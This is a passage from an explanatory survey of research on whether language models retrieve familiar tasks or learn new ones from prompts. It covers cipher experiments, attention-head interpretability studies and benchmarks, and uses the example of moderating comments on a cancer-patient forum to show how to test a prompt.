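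The examples also suggest why readable words are not always enough to classify a ciphered review, because a model can get the gist right but misread the judgement. A model that turns mediocre years into steady growth would also mislabel some reviews. Ciphered reviews are harder still because the cipher can replace function words and endings, and its substitutes are real words with misleading meanings.

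Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also had a language model play *The Gostak*, a 2001 text adventure written in an invented vocabulary with English grammar. Without web access, models could not define the game's words. After ten minutes of play, one model had worked out that a "dape" is a command, because the game kept replying "That's not a dape I recognise." The model got this information from the results of its own moves, so this is closer to learning than the translations are.

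### Invented languages with stated rules

A prompt can also state a new mapping outright. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described the rules of invented languages in plain English and gave no examples of the output. To test the view that language models only reuse superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, they used rules that call for text those patterns would make very unlikely. They ran each rule 50 times on GPT-4o, OLMo 2, a base version of Llama 3, and Qwen3 with and without written reasoning.

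In one experiment, the models wrote stories in response to three prompts. The first asked for an ordinary story. The second also asked for an ordinary story but listed some letter pairs that are rare in English. The third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. The researchers removed surrounding text, such as explanations, and measured what share of the stories' letter pairs came from the list. The table gives the median shares.

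| Model | Ordinary story | Ordinary story, rare pairs in the prompt | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

The models were therefore mostly following the instruction, not just repeating what they had seen. But listing the pairs also had a small effect on its own. This supports one objection to the search for the cipher key inside Llama 3.1, which is that surrogates may have become more probable only because they kept appearing in the prompt.

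In another experiment, the models had to add an irrelevant second verb to each verb and mark it with "-qw". When told emphatically that the second verb must be unrelated in meaning, all the models used less similar verbs. The models could therefore act on a relation between meanings, even though related verbs usually occur together in English.

The hardest rules required translating between two invented codes. In one pair, the first code marked the past, present and future tenses with "-qw", "-jx" and "-kz" respectively, while the second used "-jx", "-kz" and "-qw". A model that copied the endings would therefore change the tense. The models had to meet about 15 such requirements at once. All of them came closer to the correct answer than random strings did, and some gave it exactly.

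Performance fell sharply on a version called dan-1, in which the correct answer consists mainly of numbers and punctuation and shares no characters with the prompt. If the prompt contains "two", for example, the answer must use "2". Qwen3 with reasoning had a median similarity to the correct answer of 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 scored 0.

Qwen3 without reasoning scored no higher than GPT-4o, so writing out intermediate steps probably accounts for much of the difference. The unfamiliar output also breaks into more tokens than ordinary English, which may have made it harder to produce. Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether a model failed to represent the rule or failed to write the answer.

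The occasional exact answers show that a model can apply a mapping that was almost certainly not in its training data. The researchers searched eight large training corpora for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. But learning a task from demonstrations requires a model to infer a rule and then apply it. These experiments test only the second step, because the prompt states the mapping.

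### Models trained on ciphers

Some researchers have built or trained models specifically to work out unknown symbols. An ordinary language model represents each token by a vector that it learned in pre-training. Huang (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, instead gave each token a random vector that stayed the same throughout one text but changed in the next. The model could never learn that a particular vector stands for "love", so it had to infer every token's role from how often the token appeared and what appeared near it.

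To such a model, every text is in a new substitution cipher. Because its word vectors are arbitrary, replacing all the words according to a one-to-one key changes nothing. Huang proved that, given enough context, a model of this kind can come to predict text as well as the true probabilities of the language allow. The error shrinks as a power of the context length, and a larger vocabulary slows this less than proportionally. Given English text in a substitution cipher, the model inferred the underlying symbols with high accuracy.

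This shows that a model can infer what a symbol stands for from consistent use alone. It doesn't show that ordinary models do so, because their word vectors are fixed. When a cipher uses "today" in place of another word, they still receive the vector for "today".

Small transformers can also learn to use pairs of ciphered and plain letters. Korrapati and colleagues compared theirs with two simple programs. One only looks up letters that the prompt has already paired with their originals. The other also guesses the most common unused English letter for each new ciphered letter. The transformer was only slightly better than either program. It stayed close to them on random letters too, though it needed more pairs than on English to reach the same accuracy. Most of its success therefore required only looking up earlier pairs.

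They also trained transformers on the Vigenère cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet by a number of places that depends on the letter's position in the text. With a key of length 32, the shifts repeat every 32 letters. A transformer trained only on this key length deciphered everything correctly after 32 pairs. With fewer pairs, it did better than simple programs on English text, but lost most of this advantage on random letters.

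The same transformer then had to handle keys of other lengths:

- With a key of length 16, it should have needed 16 pairs, but it needed 32.
- With a key of length 20, it stayed near chance however many pairs it had.

The transformer had probably learned to reuse the shift from 32 places earlier. This works for a key of length 16, because 32 is a multiple of 16, but fails for a key of length 20. The transformer got the shifts from the prompt, but the rule for how they repeat came from training.

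A transformer trained on lengths from 4 to 32 levelled off at about 70% accuracy, even with 1,535 pairs. A simple program that tried every length reached perfect accuracy after 32 pairs. Korrapati and colleagues suggest that a larger model or more training might help, since theirs had only 9.5 million weights.

In *ALICE*, Shen and Smith (2025) trained a transformer with 85 million weights to recover English quotations from the ciphered text alone. The cipher gave each letter a substitute and left spaces and punctuation unchanged. On texts shorter than 128 characters, ALICE got 1.09% of characters wrong on average, compared with 7.68% for the best earlier method. On longer texts, it got 0.06% wrong. These rates count spaces and punctuation, so the error rate on letters alone is somewhat higher.

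ALICE often made five or more errors on texts shorter than about 30 characters. No method can reliably solve such short texts, because more than one English sentence may fit. Ciphered reviews have a similar limit. With a shuffle rate of 0.5, the key for Llama 3.1 has about 64,000 entries, but twenty reviews of 20 tokens each contain 400 tokens. Even a perfect method could therefore learn at most 400 entries from the prompt, and many of the surrogates would appear only once.

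Shen and Smith also varied the number of keys used in training. A model trained on 1,000 keys did not learn to solve new ciphers reliably, but one trained on 1,500 did, even though it had seen almost none of the possible keys. Models trained on fewer keys reached a low training error sooner but failed on new keys, which suggests that they had memorised the training keys.

Models trained on 750 or 1,000 keys did well on new ciphers at first, then got worse and only partly recovered. This resembles the early generalisation and later memorisation that Wurgaft and colleagues found with intermediate numbers of tasks.

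To see how ALICE solves a cipher, the researchers converted the output of each layer into text. The early layers mainly matched the frequencies of English letters, and later ones formed words, which is the order people often follow when they solve these puzzles. In one example, the word "IMAGINATION" formed over several layers and was complete only near the last layer.

Shen and Smith contrast ALICE with ChatGPT running GPT-5. They asked ChatGPT to decipher an enciphered version of "SIMPLICITY SAVES STRENGTH". It once answered "UNDERSTAND YOUR LIMITS", where two of the three words are the wrong length, and another time it gave up. ALICE got all but two letters right. But this is one puzzle, short enough to be hard for any method, and a 2025 model's failure on it is weak evidence about current models. GPT-5 also processes text as tokens that often contain several letters, which makes letter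 puzzles harder for it.

### What the designs can separate

Each design can separate some explanations of a model's success or failure but leaves others mixed together:

| Design | Can tell apart | Cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Token cipher with a random control (Fang and colleagues) | Help from a consistent key and success without one | Deciphering a surrogate and associating it with a label |
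| Ciphered languages (*Rashid*) | Knowledge of a language from training and help from the prompt | Inferring how a language works and applying what the prompt states |
| Ciphered and ordinary Manchu (Pei and colleagues) | Existing knowledge of Manchu and help from the prompt, roughly | Lost knowledge and the added difficulty of unfamiliar spellings |
| Nonsense words (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas) | Recovery from structure and learning from labelled examples | Inferring a word's meaning and guessing a typical passage |
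| Stated rules (Zimmerman and colleagues) | Following a new rule and repeating symbols from the prompt | Failure to grasp a rule and failure to write the answer |
| Random vectors (Huang) | Inference from context and knowledge of particular words | Whether ordinary models could decipher but don't, or can't |
| Ciphered and plain letters (Korrapati and colleagues) | A procedure that works for new keys and memorised keys | Working out a letter and looking it up, once the prompt has paired it |
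| Ciphered text alone (Shen and Smith) | General codebreaking and memorised keys | Learning from demonstrations and retrieving a known task, since the prompt has no demonstrations |

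## Which parts of the model retrieve and which parts learn

Most of the tests so far measure only a model's answers. Some researchers have looked inside models for the components responsible for retrieval and learning. They found that removing some components stops a model from answering with any of the labels, while removing others mainly makes it choose the wrong label. These two groups of components do have different functions, but the difference only partly matches the one between retrieving a task and learning one.

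### Attention heads and induction heads

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token in the prompt. Every layer adds to these states, and the running total is called the residual stream. The additions come from attention heads and feedforward blocks. Each attention head assigns weights to the current token and the ones before it, then adds a weighted sum of information from those positions to the current token's state. Feedforward blocks process each position separately. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and 1,024 attention heads.

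After the last layer, the model compares the final token's state with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. A closer match gives that token a higher score, which makes it more probable as the next token. Because the state is a sum, researchers can estimate how much each head directly adds to the score of "positive" or "negative".

The best-known heads are induction heads, the subject of *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). An induction head attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token and copies them. At the final "Output:" of the film prompt, it attends to the labels that followed each earlier "Output:". This takes two layers because a head in an earlier layer must first mark each token with the token before it. The induction head then attends to the tokens whose mark matches the current token.

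The usual way to find out what a head does is to remove it, by replacing its output with zeros or an average, and see what changes. The results can mislead. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, removing most other heads seemed to improve in-context learning. The suggested reason is that removing them damaged the model's ordinary predictions, which left more tokens that only the context could help predict.

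### Task vectors

Another approach is to extract the effect of the demonstrations and add it to a prompt without demonstrations. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to two papers from 2023. Hendel, Geva and Globerson found that the hidden state at the separator after the demonstrations contains a reusable representation of the task, which they called a task vector. Todd and colleagues built a similar "function vector" from the outputs of particular attention heads.

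To choose the heads, Todd and colleagues averaged each head's output at the last token over many correct prompts. They then took prompts with shuffled answers and replaced one head's output at a time with its average. They built the vector from the heads whose replacement most increased the score of the correct answer.

Wang, Tse and Zhu repeated this procedure on six models of about a billion weights. Adding the vectors to prompts without demonstrations worked well in most of the models on tasks such as naming a country's capital. It was much less effective on tasks such as classifying sentiment or hate speech, and it made one Qwen model worse. The two kinds of task also mostly relied on different heads. Results from tasks like naming capitals may therefore not apply to tasks like classifying sentiment.

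### Scoring heads for retrieval and learning

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, score every head for both abilities. They start from the stored vectors of the label tokens. With two labels, these vectors define a flat plane inside the model's much larger space of possible states. The retrieval score measures how much of a head's output lies in that plane. The learning score measures how far the part in the plane points towards the correct label and away from the wrong ones:

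```
retrieval score  =  length of the projection of a onto the space spanned by the label vectors

learning score   =  average over wrong labels of  a · (u_correct − u_wrong)
                    -------------------------------------------------------
                                      retrieval score
```

Here a is the head's output at the last token, and u is a label's stored vector. For simplicity, suppose the space has three dimensions, one for "positive", one for "negative" and one for everything else. The correct label is "negative".

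| Head | Output (positive, negative, everything else) | Retrieval score | Learning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 3, 1) | 4.24 | 0 |
| B | (−1, 1, 4) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| C | (1, 3, 0) | 3.16 | 0.63 |

Head A makes both labels more probable without favouring either. Head B shifts the balance from "positive" to "negative". If the state's component in the plane is (3, 3), adding B's output changes it to (2, 4), which is only slightly longer but points more towards "negative". Head C does some of both.

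A head with the output (−3, −3, 1) would get the same retrieval score as A, although it makes both labels less probable. The learning score does not depend on size, so an output of (−0.01, 0.01, 4) would score as high as B's. Yang, Cho and Inoue add up the scores over 50 prompts, which favours heads whose outputs reliably point in the right direction, even if weakly.

A simpler method is to pick the heads that add most to the correct label's score, but many of the heads picked this way also raised the wrong labels' scores. Removing them did not leave the model guessing among the labels, which is what should happen when real learning heads are removed.

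### What happens when the heads are removed

The researchers tested six models, with 3 to 34 billion weights, on seven classification datasets with eight demonstrations per prompt. They removed the top 3% of heads of each kind and measured accuracy and the share of answers that matched any label in the prompt, whether or not it was the correct one. Accuracy can't exceed this share, because an answer outside the label set is always wrong.

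In Llama 3 8B, removing the retrieval heads cut the share from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy also fell sharply. Removing the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share by only about 10%. The model still mostly answered with a label, but was much worse at choosing the right one. The pattern was similar in the other models, and in Llama 3 8B it held when the researchers removed anywhere from 1% to 10% of the heads.

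Removing induction heads had much the same effect as removing retrieval heads. The two groups overlap. The top 10% of induction heads ranked, on average, at about the top 20% for retrieval but only at about the top 50% for learning, which is where randomly chosen heads would rank. This makes sense because copying what followed earlier separators reveals which labels are in use, but not which one suits the query.

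Yang, Cho and Inoue also cite *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) as finding a strong overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads. But that paper reports little overlap between the top heads of each kind, although each kind scored fairly high on the other's measure. It concludes that function-vector heads, rather than induction heads, drive in-context learning.

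### Scrambled texts and new labels

If the two kinds of head are independent, it should be possible to change the prompt in a way that makes one kind unimportant without affecting the other. Yang, Cho and Inoue first scrambled the letters in the demonstrations, so that "I like it" became "tkl iieI", and kept the labels. Removing the learning heads then made almost no difference to performance, while removing the retrieval heads still severely reduced it.

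The researchers' best evidence that the learning heads depend on the demonstrations comes from a test in which they report scrambling only the demonstrations, so the model could still read the query. If the learning heads judged the query from prior knowledge alone, removing them should still have lowered accuracy. The evidence would be weaker if the scrambled demonstrations had already reduced the model to guessing, because accuracy could then fall only a little further.

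In the second check, they kept the texts and replaced the labels with numbers. Removing the retrieval heads now had little effect, while removing the learning heads did about as much harm as before. They explain that the retrieval heads recognise the old labels, which the prompt no longer uses.

Another of their results seems to conflict with that explanation. In the Llama models, removing retrieval heads identified using film reviews also brought accuracy close to zero on two datasets with labels such as "true" and "false". If the heads matter for "true" as well as "positive", it isn't clear why they should be unimportant for 0 and 1. Perhaps models use other heads for numbers.

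The number test also always used 0 for "negative" and 1 for "positive". This matches the prior association that Pan and colleagues cancelled out, so a model could do fairly well without learning anything from the pairs.

### Adding the heads' outputs to other prompts

The researchers also built task vectors from each kind of head by averaging each head's output over 50 prompts and adding up the averages. They inserted these vectors halfway through the model while it processed a query without demonstrations. In Llama 3 8B, vectors from retrieval heads raised accuracy to about the level reached with demonstrations, while vectors from learning heads helped less. In the two Qwen models, both kinds worked equally well. The researchers suggest that help with finding the labels made less difference in these models because they already answered over 20% of queries correctly without demonstrations.

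The weaker result for learning heads comes partly from the method. Suppose a learning head adds (−1, 1) to the label plane for an unfavourable review and (1, −1) for a favourable one. The average over equal numbers of each is (0, 0), so averaging removes what made it a learning head. A fixed vector can make the model answer "positive" or "negative", but it can't indicate which answer fits a review the model hasn't seen.

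This may also explain why Wang, Tse and Zhu found function vectors less useful for sentiment. Their behavioural tests compared only the scores of the permitted answers, so a model was not penalised for scoring another word higher. If they scored the vector experiments the same way, a vector that mainly points to the label set would have helped little.

The result was reversed on a writing task. Yang, Cho and Inoue asked models for short positive or negative film reviews, and a language model rated the reviews from 0 to 10. Vectors from learning heads usually improved the ratings more than vectors from retrieval heads, though in Yi-34B adding vectors made the reviews worse. The researchers conclude that learning heads capture the mapping from the request to the right kind of review.

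A simpler explanation for some of the gain may be that the learning vector helps the model recognise what the prompt asks for, which is closer to retrieval. The rating depended partly on whether the text was a film review at all. In one example, a model without a vector responded with questions such as "What is the purpose of this review?" With the learning vector, it wrote that the film was very entertaining.

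### Why one fixed vector is not enough

Xiong and colleagues show more generally what fixed vectors miss. They compared a task vector with their own method, the task operator, on prompts without demonstrations. These are the accuracies (%) for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored below 2% on all four tasks without any help:

| Task | Eight demonstrations | Task vector | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert to capitals | 100.0 | 88.3 | 100.0 |
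| Translate | 71.1 | 53.1 | 71.9 |
| Reverse a sequence | 48.4 | 6.3 | 51.6 |
| Remove duplicates | 37.5 | 2.3 | 28.1 |

The task operator rests on a simple identity. With demonstrations in the prompt, a head's output is

```
output  =  w × (output if the head ignored the demonstrations)  +  b
```

where w is the share of the head's attention that goes to the rest of the prompt, and b is what the head takes from the demonstrations. If a head gives 30% of its attention to the demonstrations, w is 0.7. The operator stores average values of w and b for each head at many positions. Because w multiplies something that depends on the query, the effect changes from one query to the next, unlike that of a fixed vector.

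Both w and b matter. When Xiong and colleagues used only one of them at the fixed template tokens in Qwen3 4B, translation accuracy fell from 67% to zero. The location of the important information depended on the task. For the capital-letter task, it was mostly in the fixed wording around the query. Reversing a sequence also depended on the positions of the query's own tokens, and removing duplicates also depended on the positions of the output tokens.

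These results don't establish that the model retrieves the tasks in the first two rows and learns those in the last two. Reversing a list is a common exercise that may well have appeared in the pre-training data. The failure of a fixed vector shows only that the demonstrations change how the model processes each input, which can happen with a task from pre-training as well as a new one.

### What these scores count as learning

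The head scores have a similar problem because finding the set of labels is a much narrower ability than recalling a task. A model can work out that the answer must be "foo" or "bar" without knowing what the task is. It can also recall a task from pre-training and use it to pick the right label, which this method counts as learning.

In one experiment, Yang, Cho and Inoue used prompts that paired countries with their capitals. They classed heads that made capital cities in general more probable as retrieval heads, and heads that favoured the correct capital over others, such as Berlin for Germany, as learning heads. But by Pan and colleagues' definition, the second group also belongs to retrieval. The model had already learned in pre-training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, so the demonstrations only had to show that the task was to name capitals.

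The learning heads' attention raises the same doubt. Retrieval heads attend to the labels in the demonstrations, as expected, but learning heads attend mainly to the query, so they may be classifying the review with knowledge the model already had. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the query comes after the demonstrations and its tokens' states may already contain information from them.

Three other findings bear on this doubt. The first is that in Llama 3 8B, the top learning heads sit on average at about layer 17 and the top retrieval heads at about layer 26, so the model appears to learn the task before recognising it. The researchers explain that the state soon favours the correct label over the wrong ones, but only later favours the labels over unrelated words. The same pattern would appear if the model first classified the review and then put the result into the prompt's format.

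Second, different datasets share many retrieval heads but few learning heads. A general procedure for learning from pairs would presumably use many of the same heads for any task. The learning heads instead vary between datasets, as heads that hold knowledge about sentiment or question types would.

In the remaining finding, removing the learning heads raised accuracy when the demonstrations called good reviews "negative" and bad ones "positive". The description doesn't make clear whether accuracy was measured against the flipped labels or the original ones, and the interpretation depends on this. If it was measured against the flipped labels, the heads were applying prior knowledge of the labels' ordinary meanings despite the demonstrations, whereas the original labels would imply that the heads were learning from the demonstrations. The researchers' explanation, that flipping invalidates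 the original mapping these heads had captured, fits the first reading better.

A direct test would give the model the same query after ordinary and after flipped demonstrations, and compare each learning head's output. The output should shift from one label towards the other if the head learns from the pairs, but keep favouring the same label if the head applies prior knowledge.

### Separate circuits in small transformers

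The distinction is clearer in small transformers trained on tasks that researchers chose. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* describes two-layer models trained on sequences of ten symbols. Each task was a table giving the probability of every symbol after every other. To predict the next symbol, a model could estimate the table from the sequence or recognise which training table had produced the sequence. The researchers found a separate circuit for each method.

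For example, suppose the sequence so far is sun, sun, rain, sun, sun, rain, sun. The first circuit uses an induction head to find the four earlier cases of "sun". Rain followed two of them, so the circuit predicts rain with a probability of about 50%. The second circuit turns each neighbouring pair into a vector and averages the vectors over the whole sequence. The average acts as a task vector. If it matches a training table in which rain follows sun 40% of the time, the model predicts rain with a probability of 40%.

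Swapping the task vector between sequences confirmed its role. When the vector from a sequence produced by one table was inserted into a model reading a sequence from another, the model predicted according to the first table. The vector mainly encoded which table was likely to apply rather than the statistics of the sequence.

Which circuit developed first depended partly on how quickly each formed. With fewer than about 94 training tables, the model usually began to memorise them before an induction head formed. When the researchers slowed the induction head's growth without changing the model's design, this threshold roughly doubled.

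Here induction heads are counted as part of learning, whereas Yang, Cho and Inoue count them as part of retrieval. The heads work the same way in both cases, but the tasks differ. In the symbol sequences, the only thing to learn is what follows an item such as "sun", so copying it solves a new task. In a film prompt, copying what follows "Output:" only supplies labels.

The recognition circuit can generalise too. In a simplified model with only that circuit, the task vector supported nearly ideal predictions on new tables if the training tables were varied enough and the vector could hold about 100 numbers, one for each entry in a table with ten symbols along each side. With few training tables, the circuit memorised them even when the vector was large enough. Finding a task vector in a language model therefore does not prove that the model is retrieving a known task.

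### Heads and ciphered prompts

No published work up to December 2026 appears to have examined which attention heads help a model learn from ciphered demonstrations. Fang and colleagues used only the logit lens, which does not trace an effect to particular heads. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) compares heads on plain and ciphered prompts, but its aim is to locate the parts of a model that respond to sensitive requests.

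In the nearest equivalent, *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on arithmetic in which each symbol's meaning changed from one sequence to the next, as it would under a new cipher key. The transformers became almost perfectly accurate and could handle kinds of arithmetic absent from training. One attention head was dedicated to copying answers. If the sequence had already given the result of combining x with y, the head reused it for y with x. Other mechanisms recognised the symbol that acts like zero in addition and ruled out impossible answers. But these models were trained only on this arithmetic, so the results don't show how an ordinary language model handles a cipher.

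The head scores would need little change to work on ciphered reviews, because the labels stay in plain English. Researchers could score every head under the bijective cipher, remove the top learning heads, and measure accuracy under both ciphers. If accuracy fell only under the bijective cipher, those heads would be using the consistent key. If it fell equally under both, they would more likely be using the words the cipher left readable.

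## What this means for relying on behaviour induced by a prompt

Most users can't inspect a model's attention heads, so they judge a prompt by its answers on the cases they tried. When those answers are good, they want to conclude something broader, such as that the model follows their examples or has inferred a rule. Whether the model retrieves a task or learns one affects how safe these conclusions are.

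### Examples that depart from common usage

Suppose a forum for cancer patients uses a language model to moderate comments. The forum lets members swear about their illness, but removes even polite comments that urge people to give up treatment. The moderators put 20 labelled comments in the prompt, including these:

| Comment | Forum's label | Likely label elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Damn this bloody disease to hell. | acceptable | toxic |
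| Have you thought of stopping chemo and trying herbs, dear? | toxic | acceptable |
| You're an idiot and nobody here likes you. | toxic | toxic |
| Good luck with the scan tomorrow! | acceptable | acceptable |

If the forum's policy and common usage agree on 95% of comments, a model that only retrieves ordinary toxicity detection will score 95%. The 5% it gets wrong will include every comment that led the forum to write its own policy. The moderators should therefore measure accuracy separately on the comments where the policy and common usage disagree.

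They can then find out whether the labels have any effect by running the same disputed comments through three versions of the prompt:

1. The demonstrations have the forum's labels.
2. The disputed demonstrations have the labels that common usage would give them.
3. The demonstrations follow the forum's policy, but A and B replace "toxic" and "acceptable", with the letters assigned at random for each prompt.

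If the model gives the same answers with the first two versions, it is ignoring the demonstrations that matter most. If it does better with the third version than with the first, it is probably relying on the usual meaning of "toxic", and the forum should choose more neutral labels.

A model that fails with 20 demonstrations may still be able to learn the policy. GPT-4 mostly failed at altered addition with two demonstrations but succeeded with eight, and some recent models need far more contrary examples than others. Kossen and colleagues found that models don't use all the information in a prompt equally, so the moderators should try the disputed examples in different positions.

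### Inputs unlike the examples

A prompt that works on this month's comments may fail when the forum attracts a new group of members. The definition of learning in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) covers this case, because it requires a learner's error to stay low wherever the new inputs come from, even if they are very unlike the examples.

The experiments used nine tasks with strings, graphs and puzzles, so that knowledge of language would give the models little help. Eight were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a string of zeros and ones contained an even number of zeros, or whether a series of moves led out of a maze. In the ninth, the model had to give the final balance in a vending machine.

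GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 each made 1.89 million predictions, with up to 100 demonstrations per prompt. Each task had one test set from the same source as the demonstrations and four others that differed from it by increasing amounts. In the maze tasks, for example, the maze size could change.

The table compares the models with simple statistical methods trained on 2,000 examples. The models' figures are averages for whichever prompt worked best. Guessing gives 50%.

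| Task | Language models | Best simple method |
|---|---|---|
| Find "abcabb" in a string | 94% | 87% |
| Check a vending machine's balance | 81% | 84% |
| Check for an even number of zeros | 80% | 95% |
| Check the result of a series of stack operations | 73% | 72% |
| Check whether one string reverses another | 61% | 72% |

The simple methods had an advantage in this comparison because they were given at least 20 times as many examples. But the models' results varied widely between tasks that a person would find similar. The models did best with 50 to 100 demonstrations, many more than most few-shot prompts contain.

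Accuracy fell as the test inputs became less like the demonstrations. In all four models, it fell fastest with chain-of-thought prompts, which ask the model to write out intermediate steps. But these prompts gave the best results on four of the nine tasks. A user who tests prompts only on inputs similar to the demonstrations may therefore choose the prompt that performs worst on other inputs.

When random words replaced the instructions, the models' accuracy started low but approached its usual level as demonstrations accumulated, so they must have got much of the task from the demonstrations. The order of the demonstrations made little difference. However, GPT-4o did at least as well when every demonstration had the negative label. Such demonstrations can't show how positive and negative inputs differ, so some of its accuracy must have come from the instructions or from what the inputs had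 in common.

The paper concludes that in-context learning is a real but weak form of learning that relies too much on accidental regularities in the examples. The experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 and left out reasoning models, which de Wynter expects to do better but still struggle with unfamiliar inputs. The accuracies are therefore a poor guide to current models, but the method of testing on inputs increasingly different from the examples is still useful.

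The forum could copy it by collecting comments like the demonstrations, then longer ones, then ones with unfamiliar slang. Suppose one prompt is right on 95% of familiar comments and 70% of unfamiliar ones, while another is right on 90% and 84%. If s is the share of unfamiliar comments, the overall accuracies are:

```
first prompt   =  95 − 25s
second prompt  =  90 − 6s
```

The second prompt is better once s exceeds 5/19, or about 26%. The first would always score higher on a test set of familiar comments.

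These are all new inputs for the same task. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) distinguishes them from changes to the task itself, such as a new policy on medical advice. A prompt that works for one kind of change may not work for the other. In theoretical work, Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, found that pre-training data with more extreme cases made it easier to select the right task when conditions changed, but harmed generalisation, especially when data was scarce. A model's success at recognising a task under unusual conditions is therefore weak evidence that it will learn a new task accurately.

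### Right answers and the rule behind them

If the model moderates well, the moderators may conclude that it has understood their policy. In *Beyond Prediction* (October 2026), Liu, Wan and Liu tested whether models could state the rule behind their correct answers.

Each input listed seven or eight attributes, each rated low, medium or high. A hidden rule used at most three or four of them. On the forum, the attributes might be insults, swearing, medical claims, links, capital letters, length and account age. One possible rule would remove a comment if its insults or medical claims were rated at least medium. Other rules required all their conditions to hold, or a minimum number of them. The prompt stated which of these three forms the rule took.

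The models saw 100 or 200 labelled examples of each of 48 rules. If several rules fitted the examples, a failure to find the true one would mean little, so the researchers checked every possible rule. In every case with 200 examples, and in all but one with 100, only the true rule fitted.

Four open models with 24 to 72 billion weights then classified new inputs. They were right 67 to 83% of the time, depending on the model and the form of the rule, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers also asked the models to state the rule, and the stated rules were right only 50 to 63% of the time when applied to new inputs. On identical inputs, the stated rules got about a third of the cases wrong that the models had classified correctly.

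The rules the models produced tended to include too many attributes. They included about seven on average, which is nearly all of the attributes, and none included exactly the ones that mattered. Only Qwen2.5 produced any rules equivalent to the true one, and it did so in 6% of the cases where all conditions had to hold.

The models may have classified new inputs by comparing them with similar examples, without forming a rule, or they may have learned part of the rule without being able to state it. The scores fit both explanations, but either way the stated rule was a poor description of what the models did.

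Fine-tuning a smaller Qwen model to state rules of one form separated the two abilities further. The model then stated 96% of new rules correctly, but its direct predictions fell to chance. When it was trained on both tasks together, it got 97% of the rules and 98% of the predictions right. A model can therefore state the right rule without using it, so a good explanation is not enough to show that its answers follow the policy.

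A mistake in a written policy may outweigh dozens of correct examples in the same prompt. When the researchers gave the models the relevant attributes and the levels that counted, most could usually state the full rule. The researchers then added one wrong level for each attribute. Although the examples still contradicted these errors, Mistral's success rate fell from 100% to 66% where all conditions had to hold, and to 16% where one was enough.

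These models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, and the rules are simpler than most policies. Still, the forum can apply the same caution by testing pairs of comments that differ in one way. For example, adding a swear word shouldn't change the label, but adding advice to stop treatment should. These pairs directly test whether the model follows the policy, without relying on the model's written explanation.

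### Benchmarks of new knowledge

A good score on a test of new material may not settle whether a model can learn. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is such a test, with 500 long documents and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Experts invented some of the content, altered real facts, or used specialised material that few training corpora would cover. One document sets out the laws of a fictional country, and the model must decide cases under them.

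The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. Without the documents, the success rate was under 1%, so nearly all the successes depended on them. This is a much cleaner control than the random cipher, under which models still did well on reviews.

But the test covers more than learning from demonstrations. Most of the documents state their rules and procedures outright, so the model has to find and apply them. One category is closer to inferring a task from examples, because the model must discover a pattern in data or work out how a simulated system behaves. In that category, the average fell to about 12%.

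The scoring is also strict. Tasks have 16.6 requirements on average, and an answer that misses any one of them fails. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, July 2026) reports that GPT-5.1, with less reasoning effort, met 76% of the requirements but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. In 281 tasks, about 15% of the total, it missed only one requirement. If each task had 16.6 independent requirements, a model would have to meet about 96% of them to solve half the tasks.

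Most of those single misses concerned local rules about the answer, such as its format or the checks it had to include. In one example, a document describes a stream of numbered events and requires an exact warning phrase if a number is missing. A model that learns what the events mean and notices the gap still fails if it leaves out the phrase. A model that scores 24% may therefore have learned more than 24% of the new material.

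Overlooking material in the prompt is still a serious and common fault. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 ignored something in the document in 55% of its failed answers and misused something in 62%, with many answers showing both faults. *Rashid* found the same fault when GPT-5.1 omitted a word from a translation even though the prompt supplied it.

Zhong and colleagues reduced the problem with a procedure that users can copy:

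1. The model lists every rule in the document that the answer must obey.
2. It writes an answer with this list in front of it.
3. It checks the answer against each rule.
4. It repairs any violations.

This raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.6% to 28.1%. Lists from other tasks made the model perform worse than usual, and general criticism with the same amount of computation didn't help. The lists covered 94% of the local rules in the scoring requirements, so the model could usually find the rules when asked. This contrasts with the hidden rules in *Beyond Prediction*, probably because copying a written rule is much easier than inferring one from examples.

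The July paper's statement that frontier models score under 24% repeats the result for GPT-5.1. That model dates from 2025, so the figure is little evidence about the models of late 2026. There are some newer results for a companion test, CL-bench Life, which Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes as 405 tasks based on messy everyday material such as conversations, fragmented notes and activity records. According to BestHub's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?*, GPT-5.5 did best with 22.2%, and twelve models averaged 14.5%. These scores don't show a lack of progress since GPT-5.1, because the material is different and apparently harder.

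Tencent built CL-bench with Fudan University, and its *Hy3 preview* already reports better context learning in a later Tencent model. A model can improve on such a test because it learns better from any document, or because its training included many tasks of the same kind. To find out which, an evaluator can test the model on a few newly written documents that are kept private.

### What testing before release can miss

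Developers test models before release, but users then supply prompts that the developers never saw. Retrieval and learning create different gaps in those tests.

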